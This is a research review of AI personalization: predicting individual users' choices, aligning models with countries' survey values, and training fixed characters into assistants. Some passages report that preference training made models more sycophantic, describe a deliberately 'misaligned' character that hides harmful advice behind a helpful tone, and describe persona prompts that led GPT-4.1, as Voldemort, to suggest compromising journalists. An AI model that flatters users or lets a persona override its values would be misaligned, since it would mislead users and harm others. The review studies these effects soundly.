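The model is given a past pair of replies without the user's choice. It generates an explanation of what the user might value and predicts the choice. The program discards every explanation that led to a wrong prediction. It runs this process ten times on different random subsets of the user's pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts a few choices held back for validation. The model writes a short persona description from these explanations. The program then repeats the search with the persona in the prompt to find the most informative examples. The finished prompt contains the persona and those examples.

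The validation step is weak for users with little data because it uses 20% of a user's pairs, which is one or two choices for a typical Chatbot Arena user. A useless explanation predicts a single choice correctly half the time, so with ten attempts some will pass by luck.

### Results by model size

The table shows the share of choices each method predicted correctly. GPO, VPL and PAL are the trained methods that summarise a user's past choices as numbers. For the two smaller models, the "persona and examples" row uses instructions for writing personas that Ryan and colleagues optimised with the 70-billion-parameter model.

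| Method | Arena 3B | Arena 8B | Arena 70B | PRISM 3B | PRISM 8B | PRISM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without personal data | 54.2% | 53.7% | 56.7% | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Selected examples | 53.2% | 55.1% | 62.0% | 51.7% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 54.8% | 61.6% | 62.0% | 52.1% | 55.2% | 57.0% |
| GPO | 53.9% | 56.7% | 58.1% | 55.3% | 56.5% | 55.7% |
| VPL | 56.7% | 54.9% | – | 58.3% | 58.2% | – |
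| PAL | 60.6% | 56.7% | – | 56.8% | 54.2% | – |
| Ordinary reward model | 69.0% | 68.3% | 71.5% | 61.7% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| Ordinary reward model with persona and examples | 66.6% | 69.7% | 72.2% | 61.2% | 62.7% | 63.4% |

Selected examples raised the largest model's accuracy by 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM, but the smallest model gained almost nothing from any version of SynthesizeMe. The best trained personalization methods were well ahead at the smallest size, with PAL at 60.6% on Chatbot Arena and VPL at 58.3% on PRISM. At 8 billion parameters, SynthesizeMe's prompt was the most accurate on Chatbot Arena and VPL was the most accurate on PRISM. At 70 billion, the prompt beat GPO on both, but the researchers lacked the hardware to train VPL and PAL on a model that large.

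Prompting compares better with training when the model is larger, but size alone doesn't determine which works better. On PRISM, VPL with the 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as the best prompt with the 70-billion-parameter one. PAL got worse on both datasets when Ryan and colleagues moved it from the smallest model to the middle one.

Small models seem to lack the ability to use the examples. Ryan and colleagues also built prompts with one model and used them with another, and the size of the model *using* the prompt mattered most. GPT-4o-mini benefited even from prompts that the smallest Llama had built. A company could therefore use a cheap model to go through everyone's history and build the prompts, and use an expensive one only for the predictions.

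The personas contributed less than the examples. With a persona alone, the largest model scored 53.7% on Chatbot Arena and 53.8% on PRISM, slightly below its scores with no personal data. Ryan and colleagues checked the personas against what PRISM users had said they wanted from an AI. GPT-4o-mini judged the largest model's personas a strong match for the right user 56% of the time and for a random user 46 to 47% of the time. Because the personas fit a random user nearly as well as the right one, they can't help much in predicting individual choices.

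The effect of describing the user's demographics varied with model size in the opposite direction. The description raised the smallest model's accuracy on PRISM to 55.0%, higher than any SynthesizeMe prompt did, but left the largest model's accuracy at 53.9%.

On Chatbot Arena, each additional past choice raised accuracy by about 0.8 points, up to the 15 that Ryan and colleagues tested. The accuracy for each number of choices includes only users who made at least that many, so part of the rise could come from heavy users being easier to predict. PRISM showed no similar rise. Ryan and colleagues suggest that extra choices there mostly come from longer conversations about the same subject, and so reveal little new about the user.

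### What the error margins permit

The published percentages imply that the Chatbot Arena test contains only 284 pairs, so the 5.3-point gain for the largest model amounts to 15 pairs. Ryan and colleagues give each prompted score a 95% margin of about 4 points on either side, so the ranges for the two scores overlap. Even that margin looks too narrow, because they apparently counted each pair twice, once for each order of the replies. GPO's margins are about the same, and those for VPL, PAL and the ordinary reward model are 5 to 6 points. PAL's lead over the prompts at the smallest model size is therefore no more certain than the prompts' lead at the largest.

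PRISM has about ten times as many test pairs, and the margins of error on the prompted scores are about 1.2 points. The largest model's gain of 3.4 points is well above that. But pairs made from the same four replies are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater here too.

The scores are close to 50% partly because of the filter. Suppose a model predicts 65% of all choices correctly, and the five filtering models, including this one, agree on 40% of the pairs and are right on 80% of those. Filtering out those pairs removes 32 of the model's 65 correct answers per hundred, leaving 33 correct out of 60, or 55%. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the test, was one of the five filtering models, so the filter directly lowers the prompted scores in the table. It lowers the scores of models that Ryan and colleagues trained afterwards somewhat less.

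Choices in PRISM are also hard to predict because the two replies often differ very little, so a choice between them may be close to random. The models were instructed to keep replies under 50 words, and after the opening question both replies came from the same model.

Results from newer models confirm that PRISM has a limit of this kind. Without personal data, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted 68.1% of the Chatbot Arena choices, far more than any prompted Llama, but only 56.5% of those in PRISM. With SynthesizeMe, its accuracy fell to 66.4% on Chatbot Arena and rose to 57.8% on PRISM, the same as Llama 70B. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google trained the model on the public Chatbot Arena data, which would explain its lead there. SynthesizeMe improved accuracy in 12 of 14 combinations of newer model and dataset, mostly by one to three points.

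### The ordinary reward model

In most columns, the best single method was an ordinary reward model that Ryan and colleagues fine-tuned on everyone's pooled choices, without tailoring it to individual users. It beat every prompt and every personal method at every size. Adding SynthesizeMe's output to it made little difference. The best combined score on Chatbot Arena was 72.2%, which means it judged two more pairs correctly than the ordinary model alone.

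The comparison is uneven because the methods trained on different data. The ordinary model can learn from people who made only one choice, so it trained on the unfiltered data, about 23,000 entries from Chatbot Arena and 44,000 from PRISM. The personal methods need several choices per user. After filtering, Chatbot Arena had only 23 training users, which is very few for learning how tastes vary. PRISM had 280, and the trained personal methods did better relative to prompting there. The combination was also at a disadvantage on Chatbot Arena because only 18% of its training entries included a persona.

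Still, a model with no information about the user shouldn't correctly predict 70% of choices that depend on personal taste. The filter kept pairs on which five models disagreed, but only one person judged each pair, so nobody knows how often other people would have chosen differently. Many of these pairs probably had a reply that most visitors would prefer, for reasons that the five models misjudged and the reward model learned. If so, the largest improvement available on this test comes from learning shared taste, as on the Reddit summaries that Dong and colleagues used.

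*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model to write a persona of the user and a scoring guide before it scores a reply. The model improved on the best earlier results on such benchmarks by 2.3% on average.

### The same people, two years later

Predicting people's choices between old replies only approximates giving them better ones. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues had 530 PRISM participants chat with four models without telling them which was which. The first was the generic Llama 3.1 8B. The second was the same model after DPO on all participants' pooled earlier choices. The third combined DPO with a learned embedding for each user, which acts like ten extra words at the start of the prompt. The fourth model's weights were unchanged, but it received a description of the user, which contained either demographics alone or demographics and a summary that GPT-4o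 had written from the user's PRISM data. This fourth model had 8 billion parameters for half of the participants and 70 billion for the other half.

| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Rating compared with the generic model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with user embedding | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| DPO on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

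Training clearly beat prompting, and most of its advantage came from the pooled data. The user embedding raised ratings by 1.5 points, a small but statistically significant gain. When participants ranked the models after whole conversations, the two trained versions were too close to tell apart.

Length partly explains why the prompted model did poorly. Its first replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the trained ones, and an extra 100 characters raised the odds of being chosen by 57%. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted model was no longer significantly less likely than the generic one to come first. The version with the user embedding still had a significant lead.

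Prompts with only demographics averaged a rating of 52, and prompts with the summary averaged 59, about the same as the generic model. Neither included examples of the participant's choices, so the experiment did not test how well selected examples would work. Kirk and colleagues also caution that they did not try to optimise the prompts and that stronger models would probably use them better.

As a side effect, preference training made the models more sycophantic (readier to flatter and agree) and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants rated replies with these traits higher than others of the same length. A gain in ratings over one session may therefore overstate how well a model serves someone like Dana, who would do better with an assistant that corrects her about antibiotics.

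Participants in the experiment rated and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting, and the two resulting orders agreed on just under 80% of pairs, which is a rough upper limit for any predictor. GPT-4o, given each participant's profile and asked to play them, read the same conversations and agreed with the human ranking on about 61% of pairs. It still got the average standing of the four models nearly right, because errors about individuals largely cancel out.

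### Imitating a hundred people

*YNTP-100* (Ding and Ito, 2025) tested whether a model can imitate a person, rather than whether it can give replies that person would choose. The study had 100 participants, about a third writing in each of English, Chinese and Japanese. For five days, each person chatted with computer-controlled characters in a simulated shared house, who asked questions such as what they would do with a large sum of money. The researchers used the first four days' conversations to adapt a model to each person, then had it predict that person's replies on the fifth day.

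Ding and Ito scored the predictions on six measures. Three compare the prediction's content with the real reply, and three concern style, such as matching the real reply's length. They converted each measure into standard deviations above or below the average of all the configurations they tried. The table gives the overall averages for the models they tested in more than one way. In the middle column, the model first infers the person's style from past replies and then writes.

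| Model | Past replies in the prompt | Style inferred first | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-ELYZA 8B | 0.49 | – | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.97 | 1.02 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.83 | 0.98 | – |

The ranking of methods changes from model to model. Fine-tuning was clearly best for GPT-4o-mini, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly better with a prompt that inferred style first. For Qwen3-14B, fine-tuning tied with plain examples, and inferring the style made results worse. Gemini and Claude came second and third overall using prompts alone, but Ding and Ito fine-tuned neither model, so there are no trained versions of the strongest models for comparison.

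Llama 3.1 8B behaved like the smallest model in Ryan and colleagues' test. It produced repetitive text when its prompt included past replies, whereas fine-tuning raised its score to 0.22. Size can't fully explain the repetition, since ELYZA, a Japanese version of a Llama model of the same size, used the examples well.

Fine-tuning also improved style more than content. In English, it raised GPT-4o-mini's score for matching the length of the real reply from 0.24 to 0.63, but lowered its score for similarity in meaning from 0.43 to 0.38, below that of the same model with no personal data. In Chinese and Japanese, both scores rose. Another style measure, the share of different words in a reply, is higher for varied wording whether or not the person writes that way. It also tends to be higher for short replies, so a model that learns to be brief improves on both this measure and the length score.

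DPO did poorly for Ding and Ito, who built each preference pair from the person's own reply and the untrained model's, as Jin and colleagues did. In English, Qwen3-14B's six scores were almost the same after DPO as with no personal data. The best DPO configuration scored −0.46, far below ordinary fine-tuning on the same people's replies.

### Whether better predictions mean better replies

Developers use reward models mainly to improve what a language model writes. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined whether a reward model's accuracy on such benchmarks predicts that improvement. Their benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (a separate test despite the similar name), has 2,830 questions, each from a different person and paired with a list of points that the person wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply to each question that covers those points and another that avoids them. Human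 raters gave the two kinds of reply fairly similar scores for general quality, but about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5, respectively, for covering the person's points.

Ma and colleagues then used six reward models to improve the replies of a very small language model. In one test, each reward model picked the best of 16 replies. In the other, it guided proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that changes the language model's weights. A larger model scored the results against each person's list. Without a reward model, the small model's replies had averaged 0.136.

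| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

With both best-of-16 sampling and PPO, the most accurate reward model gave the best replies, but the least accurate, InternLM2 1.8B, came second. The rank correlation between accuracy and reply quality is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for PersonalRewardBench. Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark predicts reply quality well, but with six models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The correlations also depend heavily on InternLM2 1.8B, and would be 0.7 and 0.9 without it.

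Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about personalisation. The six reward models had no information about the user, so they could predict a person's choices only where those matched general taste. Ma and colleagues also ran PPO without the KL penalty, which is normally used to keep a model from learning to produce text that the reward model overrates. That may be why training with InternLM2 20B lowered the score on arts questions from 0.123 to 0.007, even though that reward model was fairly accurate.

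*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) reports an equally weak link for reward models that do use personal data. When reward models guided the language model's choice of words during writing, those whose accuracy differed by 20 points led to almost identical replies. For language models above 3 billion parameters, putting the user's examples in the prompt worked better than using any of the reward models.

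## Aligning a model with the values of a country

Preference data is scarce for most countries. PRISM, for example, has only nine participants from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil. But social scientists have surveyed people's values in about a hundred countries. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned survey answers from 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 preference pairs, then used some of the pairs to train models for particular countries.

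### From a survey answer to a preference pair

The answers come from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. Agarwal and colleagues kept only questions about how people should behave or which goals are worth pursuing, such as whether children should be obedient. They dropped questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal beliefs and habits, because the answers don't indicate what an assistant should recommend. This left 41 of the 59 groups of related questions. They sampled 100 respondents from each of the 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

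One published example is based on a Brazilian woman in her fifties who had evidently told the survey that she would not join an unofficial strike. In the first stage, a language model received her demographic details, the survey questions and her answers. It had to invent a realistic situation in which she might ask an AI for advice, with one short reply that fitted her answers and another that argued the opposite. In this example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety after two accidents in a month.

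In the second stage, a model expanded each short reply into a full answer that took the same position. The final preferred reply advises the worker to stay out of the strike, which could get her fired, and to report the hazards through official channels. The rejected reply argues that management can't fire everyone if enough people join.

The first stage produced five pairs for each person and question group. That makes 410,000 pairs, fewer than the half a million that Agarwal and colleagues report.

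They checked 50 pairs by hand and judged that 98% reflected the respondent's answers, although one scenario included a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. They also tested whether a simple classifier could tell which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89% of the time using the original answers and 78% using the generated pairs, compared with 20% for guessing, so the rewriting preserved most of the differences between countries. But the respondents never saw the replies, and the Brazilian woman, for example, might oppose unofficial strikes in general and still support one at a factory where people keep getting hurt.

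### Testing the trained models on GLOBE

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train separate Llama 3.1 8B adapters for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They trained each adapter on 17,400 to 18,900 preference pairs from its country alone.

To test whether the models had learned more than the survey's own questions, they used GLOBE, a study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. It scores each society on nine dimensions, such as performance orientation, assertiveness and gender egalitarianism. The test has 100 dilemmas for each dimension, such as whether a company should pay equal bonuses or reward its best performers. The model wrote an answer to each dilemma, and GPT-5 Mini rated it from 1 to 7 on the relevant dimension. If $m_d$ is the model's average rating on dimension $d$ and $g_{c,d}$ is the score of country $c$, the error is

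$$\text{error}_c = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=1}^{9} |m_d - g_{c,d}|.$$

For India, training lowered the error from 1.304 to 0.943, a reduction of 27.7%. The smallest reduction was 15.7%, for Japan, and all five reductions were statistically significant. Telling the untrained model which country the user came from lowered the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not significant. Adding the country's nine GLOBE scores to the prompt gave inconsistent results and often didn't help, even though the same scores were used to grade the model. A small model may struggle to turn a score for assertiveness into advice about a job application.

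Both prompts only described the country, without examples of how its people had answered, so the study compares training to prompting with a description and doesn't test steering with examples in the prompt. The trained models also had far more information than a country's name provides.

The quality of the pairs mattered as well as their number. Training on 5,000 of the Indian pairs lowered the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for 5,000 pairs that the same procedure generated from invented Indian personas. The method also worked on other models, but less well. For Brazil, it lowered the error of two Qwen 2.5 models by 6.7% and 6.0%.

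Agarwal and colleagues then showed people in India, Brazil and Japan pairs of replies and asked which was more typical of values commonly held in their country. Evaluators chose the trained model's reply over the untrained model's with probability 0.66 overall. The figures were 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the result was not significant. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, a dataset of real people's choices, the overall figure was 0.57, which was also not significant.

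The evaluators judged only the 36 dilemmas, out of 900, on which the two models' GLOBE scores differed most. This makes differences easier to see, but on a typical dilemma the replies would be more alike and the preference probably weaker. The evaluators were also mostly young men. Of the 68 in India, 53 were men and 52 were under 30.

### Five models that resemble one another

The main failure is that the trained models differ too little from one another. By the same measure as the error, the five countries' GLOBE profiles differ from one another by 0.494 on average, but the five models differ by only 0.089, which means DPO kept about 18% of the variation between countries. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies kept 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two, so the data can support more variation than DPO preserved.

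Most of the improvement on GLOBE seems to be a shift that all five models share. If India's model is about as far from the other four as the average pair is from each other, another country's model would be at most 0.089 further from India's profile than India's own model is, with an error of 1.03 or less. That is still 21% below the untrained model's error, so training on any of the other countries would have produced at least three-quarters of India's gain. Testing each model against the other countries' profiles would show this directly.

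The formula that Slocum and colleagues derived for DPO suggests one reason for the compression. With $\beta = 0.1$, as here, and an original model that gives both sides of a dilemma equal probability, majorities of 60% in one country and 80% in another become about 98% and 99.9999%, so a difference of 20 points shrinks to 2. Supervised fine-tuning would ideally preserve the original percentages. But in the GLOBE test every model always produced its most probable next word, which hides differences in degree whatever the training method.

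Training can also reduce the variety of answers within a country. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had models imitate respondents to the World Values Survey in 12 countries, using a description of about 60 words for each person. The table shows exact-match accuracy on six questions that were not in the training data, and the standard deviation of the models' answers as a percentage of the human standard deviation.

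| Model | Accuracy | Spread kept |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question, for everyone | 52.6% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4% | 73% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, supervised fine-tuning | 52.9% | 68% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, DPO | 53.0% | 62% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 49.7% | 64% |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 57.9% | 50% |

Both kinds of training made the 9-billion-parameter model much more accurate, but only as accurate as giving everyone the most common answer. The larger model did better but lost more of the spread in people's answers. It kept 70% to 87% of that spread in the rich Western countries in the sample but only 11% in Nigeria. Sampling answers at random from the model's probabilities barely helped: it changed 3.7% of the larger model's answers and raised the share of the spread it kept from 50% to 51%.

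Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce the differences between personas from different countries. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on survey answers from 14 countries. They measured how much personas from different countries disagreed in their answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Real people scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning, and all scored below 11 afterwards.

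Agreement with real respondents still rose, partly because the measure gives some credit for answers close to theirs. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of respondents chose "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time. Giving that answer every time would still score about 74 out of 100.

Improving a model's match to the groups it represents worst can also move the error elsewhere. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, trained a Polish model, Bielik 11B, on the five demographic personas it matched worst, out of 63 from three countries. The match improved for all five, and the misalignment fell by 16.8%, but older Chinese people replaced older Americans as the group the model matched worst.

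### Training on the percentages

An alternative is to train a model on the share of a group that chose each answer. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, did this for 22 groups of Americans, such as people living in the South, using 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center. Training minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_H(\cdot\,|\,q,g)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,q,g)\big),$$

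where $p_H$ is the distribution of answers that group $g$ gave to question $q$, and $p_\theta$ is the model's. If the group splits 60/40, this loss is lowest when the model also splits 60/40.

Predictions were scored by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. Predicting "very likely" when most people chose "somewhat likely" therefore gives a smaller distance than predicting "very unlikely". The table shows the distances for about 500 questions on topics that were not in the training data. Treating every answer as equally likely gives a distance of 0.178, and resampling the real respondents gives 0.031.

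| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group named in the prompt, best wording | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| Group named, with five examples | 0.186 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.166 |
| Trained on the percentages | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

Suh and colleagues report that training reduced the gap by up to 46% compared with the best alternative. The published distances, including those for a second survey, imply reductions of 32% to 42%.

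On this test, the examples in the prompt made every model worse, even though each example gave the group's real percentages on a similar question. Meister and colleagues had found that five examples of the same kind helped most of their models. The format may explain the difference. Suh and colleagues had base models write the percentages as structured data, and they acknowledge that this may not have been the best prompt.

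They also tested the models with the wrong group named in the prompt, a kind of check missing from the GLOBE results. The trained Llama 2 7B's predictions generally got worse as the named group's level of education moved further from the real group's, even for levels of education it hadn't seen in training. The untrained model showed no such pattern. The trained model was therefore using the label and had not simply learned how Americans in general answer surveys.

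*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to whole countries. Its method did better than the alternatives even for countries not in the training data, but the models still struggled, especially with new questions.

Training a model on percentages is more useful to a pollster than to someone who wants advice. The factory worker needs a recommendation, and the share of Brazilians who would strike doesn't provide one.

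### Country personas in the prompt

Naming a country may have had weak results in Agarwal and colleagues' test partly because the wording told the model where the *user* was from. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared three wordings on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. The table shows how much each wording reduced the distance between the model's answers and the country's real ones. The starting distance was between 0.31 and 0.37, and a negative number means the distance grew.

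| Wording | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is from the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as if you are from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predict how someone from there would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, and telling the model about the user worked worst for all four. The gains were largest on religion and other subjects where differences between countries are well known, and smallest on trust in institutions. For Britain, Canada and the United States, Qwen matched people's real answers less closely when asked for a prediction than when asked the plain question.

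Country personas can also move a model's answers further from people's. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, asked 200 people in five countries about situations where a local custom conflicts with a personal preference. They compared the share who favoured the preference with the models' answers. Adding the participants' country and demographic details to the prompt lowered the average error from 0.278 to 0.217 for OLMo 2 7B and from 0.188 to 0.146 for Qwen 3 4B. But it raised the error from 0.092 to 0.128 for DeepSeek 7B, which without a persona had been much closer to people's answers than the other two models. Llama and GPT-5.4-mini got slightly worse, and Mistral hardly changed.

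Another option is to put examples of a country's answers in the prompt. *Self-Alignment* (2024) reports that such examples improved five models, to varying degrees. Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, compared them with training for 18 countries. The table shows how closely three reasoning models matched each country's most common answers, with 100 for a perfect match. Every prompt named the country.

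| Method | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country named only | 61.2 | 64.1 | 65.6 |
| Survey answers as examples | 60.4 | 62.1 | 67.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.9 | 64.9 | 66.0 |
| Summary of the country's norms | 61.7 | 65.8 | 68.2 |

Examples made the two smaller models worse but helped the largest one more than training did. This fits the pattern in Ryan and colleagues' test, where only larger models made good use of a person's past choices. But the training set had only 65 answers per country. The summaries, which the models wrote from survey answers, worked better than the raw examples at every model size.

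### Representing a country or stereotyping it

On GLOBE, training brought the models closer to the target countries on seven of the nine dimensions. It made them worse on humane orientation and hardly changed them on gender egalitarianism. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that gender egalitarianism conflicts with Llama's earlier safety training. Their data does include unequal views, so if a respondent believed that men have more right to a job than women, the preferred reply argues for that position. But if the original model gives such a reply one time in a million, the reply will still almost never appear even if DPO makes it seven times as likely.

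The prompts that Wedgwood and colleagues tested, by contrast, worked relatively well on gender roles. A model can predict that many people in a country hold a view without recommending it, but an assistant that gives advice can't separate prediction from recommendation so easily. Matching a country's average more closely may mean advising a woman to give up a job. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether that would be faithful representation or harmful bias.

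Even when a country's average is harmless, it can be wrong for the person asking. One evaluator in Japan wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony, but that they personally cared more about individual expression. A model trained for Japan would probably serve this person worse. The human evaluation can't detect this problem, because evaluators judged which reply was more *typical* of the country, and they could have picked a stereotype.

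"Typical" is a doubtful target because participants in the survey by Borah and colleagues agreed with one another least when the situation was set in their own country. People who know a custom well may also know when it's acceptable to ignore it. The models were poor at recognising which situations divide people, with a correlation of at most 0.24 between their uncertainty and participants' disagreement.

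On average, the models also let a personal preference override the custom more often in Western and Latin American settings than in East Asian, South Asian or Middle Eastern ones. An assistant told only that a user lives in India might therefore give her stated wishes less weight than those of a user in Canada.

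## Training a fixed character into an assistant

Developers may also want an assistant to have a character of its own, whatever the user's country or tastes. Leading labs train this character into the weights but publish few details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training*. They gave 11 characters to each of three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Some characters, such as "sarcastic" and "poetic", are mainly ways of speaking, while others concern values. The "loving" character cares for all living beings, "flourishing" puts the good of humanity first, and "misaligned" hides harmful advice behind a helpful tone.

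### From a written character to new weights

Each character begins as a constitution, a hand-written list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous character's constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers questions in character, with the constitution in its system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation). The small model answers the same questions without those instructions. Maiya and colleagues pair the two answers, mark the larger model's as preferred, and train the small model on the pairs with DPO. The training prompts leave out the constitution, so the small model has to learn the character as its default.

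Jin and colleagues, and Ding and Ito, also used the untrained model's replies as the rejected ones, but DPO did poorly. It may have worked for Maiya and colleagues because they added a term to the loss that directly rewards reproducing the preferred answer, as supervised fine-tuning does. Another possible reason is that a sarcastic character is defined largely by how it differs from a standard assistant, which is less true of a real person's writing. Still, two models' answers differ in many ways unrelated to character. *Persona Cartography*, which adapted the method to personality traits, reports cleaner results when the larger model wrote the rejected answers too.

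In the last stage, the small model generates text about itself. Maiya and colleagues gave it ten reflective tasks, such as writing a letter to an earlier version of itself, and collected 1,000 responses to each. They added 2,000 conversations in which the model played both sides. A Llama model with a nonchalant persona wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The model wrote all this text with the constitution in its prompt, but the researchers removed the constitution before using the text for supervised fine-tuning.

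Both stages therefore start from a prompted model and train the prompt's effect into the weights. This is worthwhile only if the trained character is more robust than the prompted one.

### Testing the characters

When asked where to buy steroids, the trained Llamas all declined to help, but each in its own style. The sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic one mentioned rivers carving stone. To measure such differences, Maiya and colleagues told the model to pick one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, and to answer a question in that manner without revealing its choice. A judge model then guessed which trait it had picked. They didn't ask models to describe themselves because those descriptions match people's impressions only weakly.

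From 25,000 answers covering about 150 traits, they calculated Elo scores, which are used in chess and are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale. If one trait's score is 400 points above another's, the model picks it ten times as often. Training on the loving or flourishing constitution raised the scores of kindly traits and lowered those of traits such as arrogance, even though the constitutions mostly describe desired behaviour. Training on the misaligned constitution did the reverse. The three models' rankings of the traits also became more alike, with the average correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. But the judge was the same GLM model that had played the characters for the training data, and no human raters checked its guesses.

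Next, the researchers tried to make the models drop their characters by adding instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." to 500 questions. A classifier then identified the character from each reply. Models given a character through a system prompt often replied as a generic assistant instead. Activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state, preserved the character much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Training gave the highest average classifier accuracy across the models.

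In a second test, the original model answered a question in its usual manner, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. The first two rows of the table give the classifier's F1 score for recognising the character in that second reply, where 1 means no errors. The other rows show how often the judge found the fully trained model's replies more coherent than the alternative's.

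| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In character after a neutral reply, DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| In character after a neutral reply, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than with a system prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than with activation steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| More coherent than with DPO only | 77% | 75% | 88% |

The introspective text clearly helped. The lead over prompting is less certain for Gemma, whose 57% has a standard error of six points and could be due to chance. Maiya and colleagues noticed that Gemma exaggerates a prompted character less than the other two models do, so part of those models' gain over prompting may come from reduced exaggeration.

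It is also debatable whether a character should survive all these attempts to dislodge it. Several of the added instructions only ask for a neutral tone. If a user asks a sarcastic assistant for a neutral tone because she has a question about her mother's illness, an assistant that stays sarcastic is ignoring a reasonable request, yet the test counts this as a success.

### When a prompt goes deeper than fine-tuning

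Berczi, Kim and colleagues reached a nearly opposite conclusion in June 2026 with Personascope, a set of 30 tests for any combination of model, persona and method. A judge model scores the answers, and the tests give two main scores from 0 to 1. Depth combines five measures of identity, including whether the model calls itself by the persona's name, denies being an AI, and stays in character when told to stop. Value drift combines six measures of behaviour, mostly whether the persona makes the model more willing to do or recommend harmful things.

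The table shows four ways of turning GPT-4.1 into Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books.

| Method | Depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, persona tied to a tag in the prompt | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version given only examples refused to help, while the fine-tuned one suggested finding something compromising in their past. The wording of the system prompt also mattered. "You are Lord Voldemort" on its own gave a depth of 0.85 but a drift of only 0.18, so the model adopted most of the villain's values because of the further instruction to answer in character. A Marie Curie persona had high depth and no drift.

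Berczi and colleagues did not include activation steering in this comparison. They used only 8 to 32 samples per test, but the methods ranked in the same order when a second judge model scored the answers.

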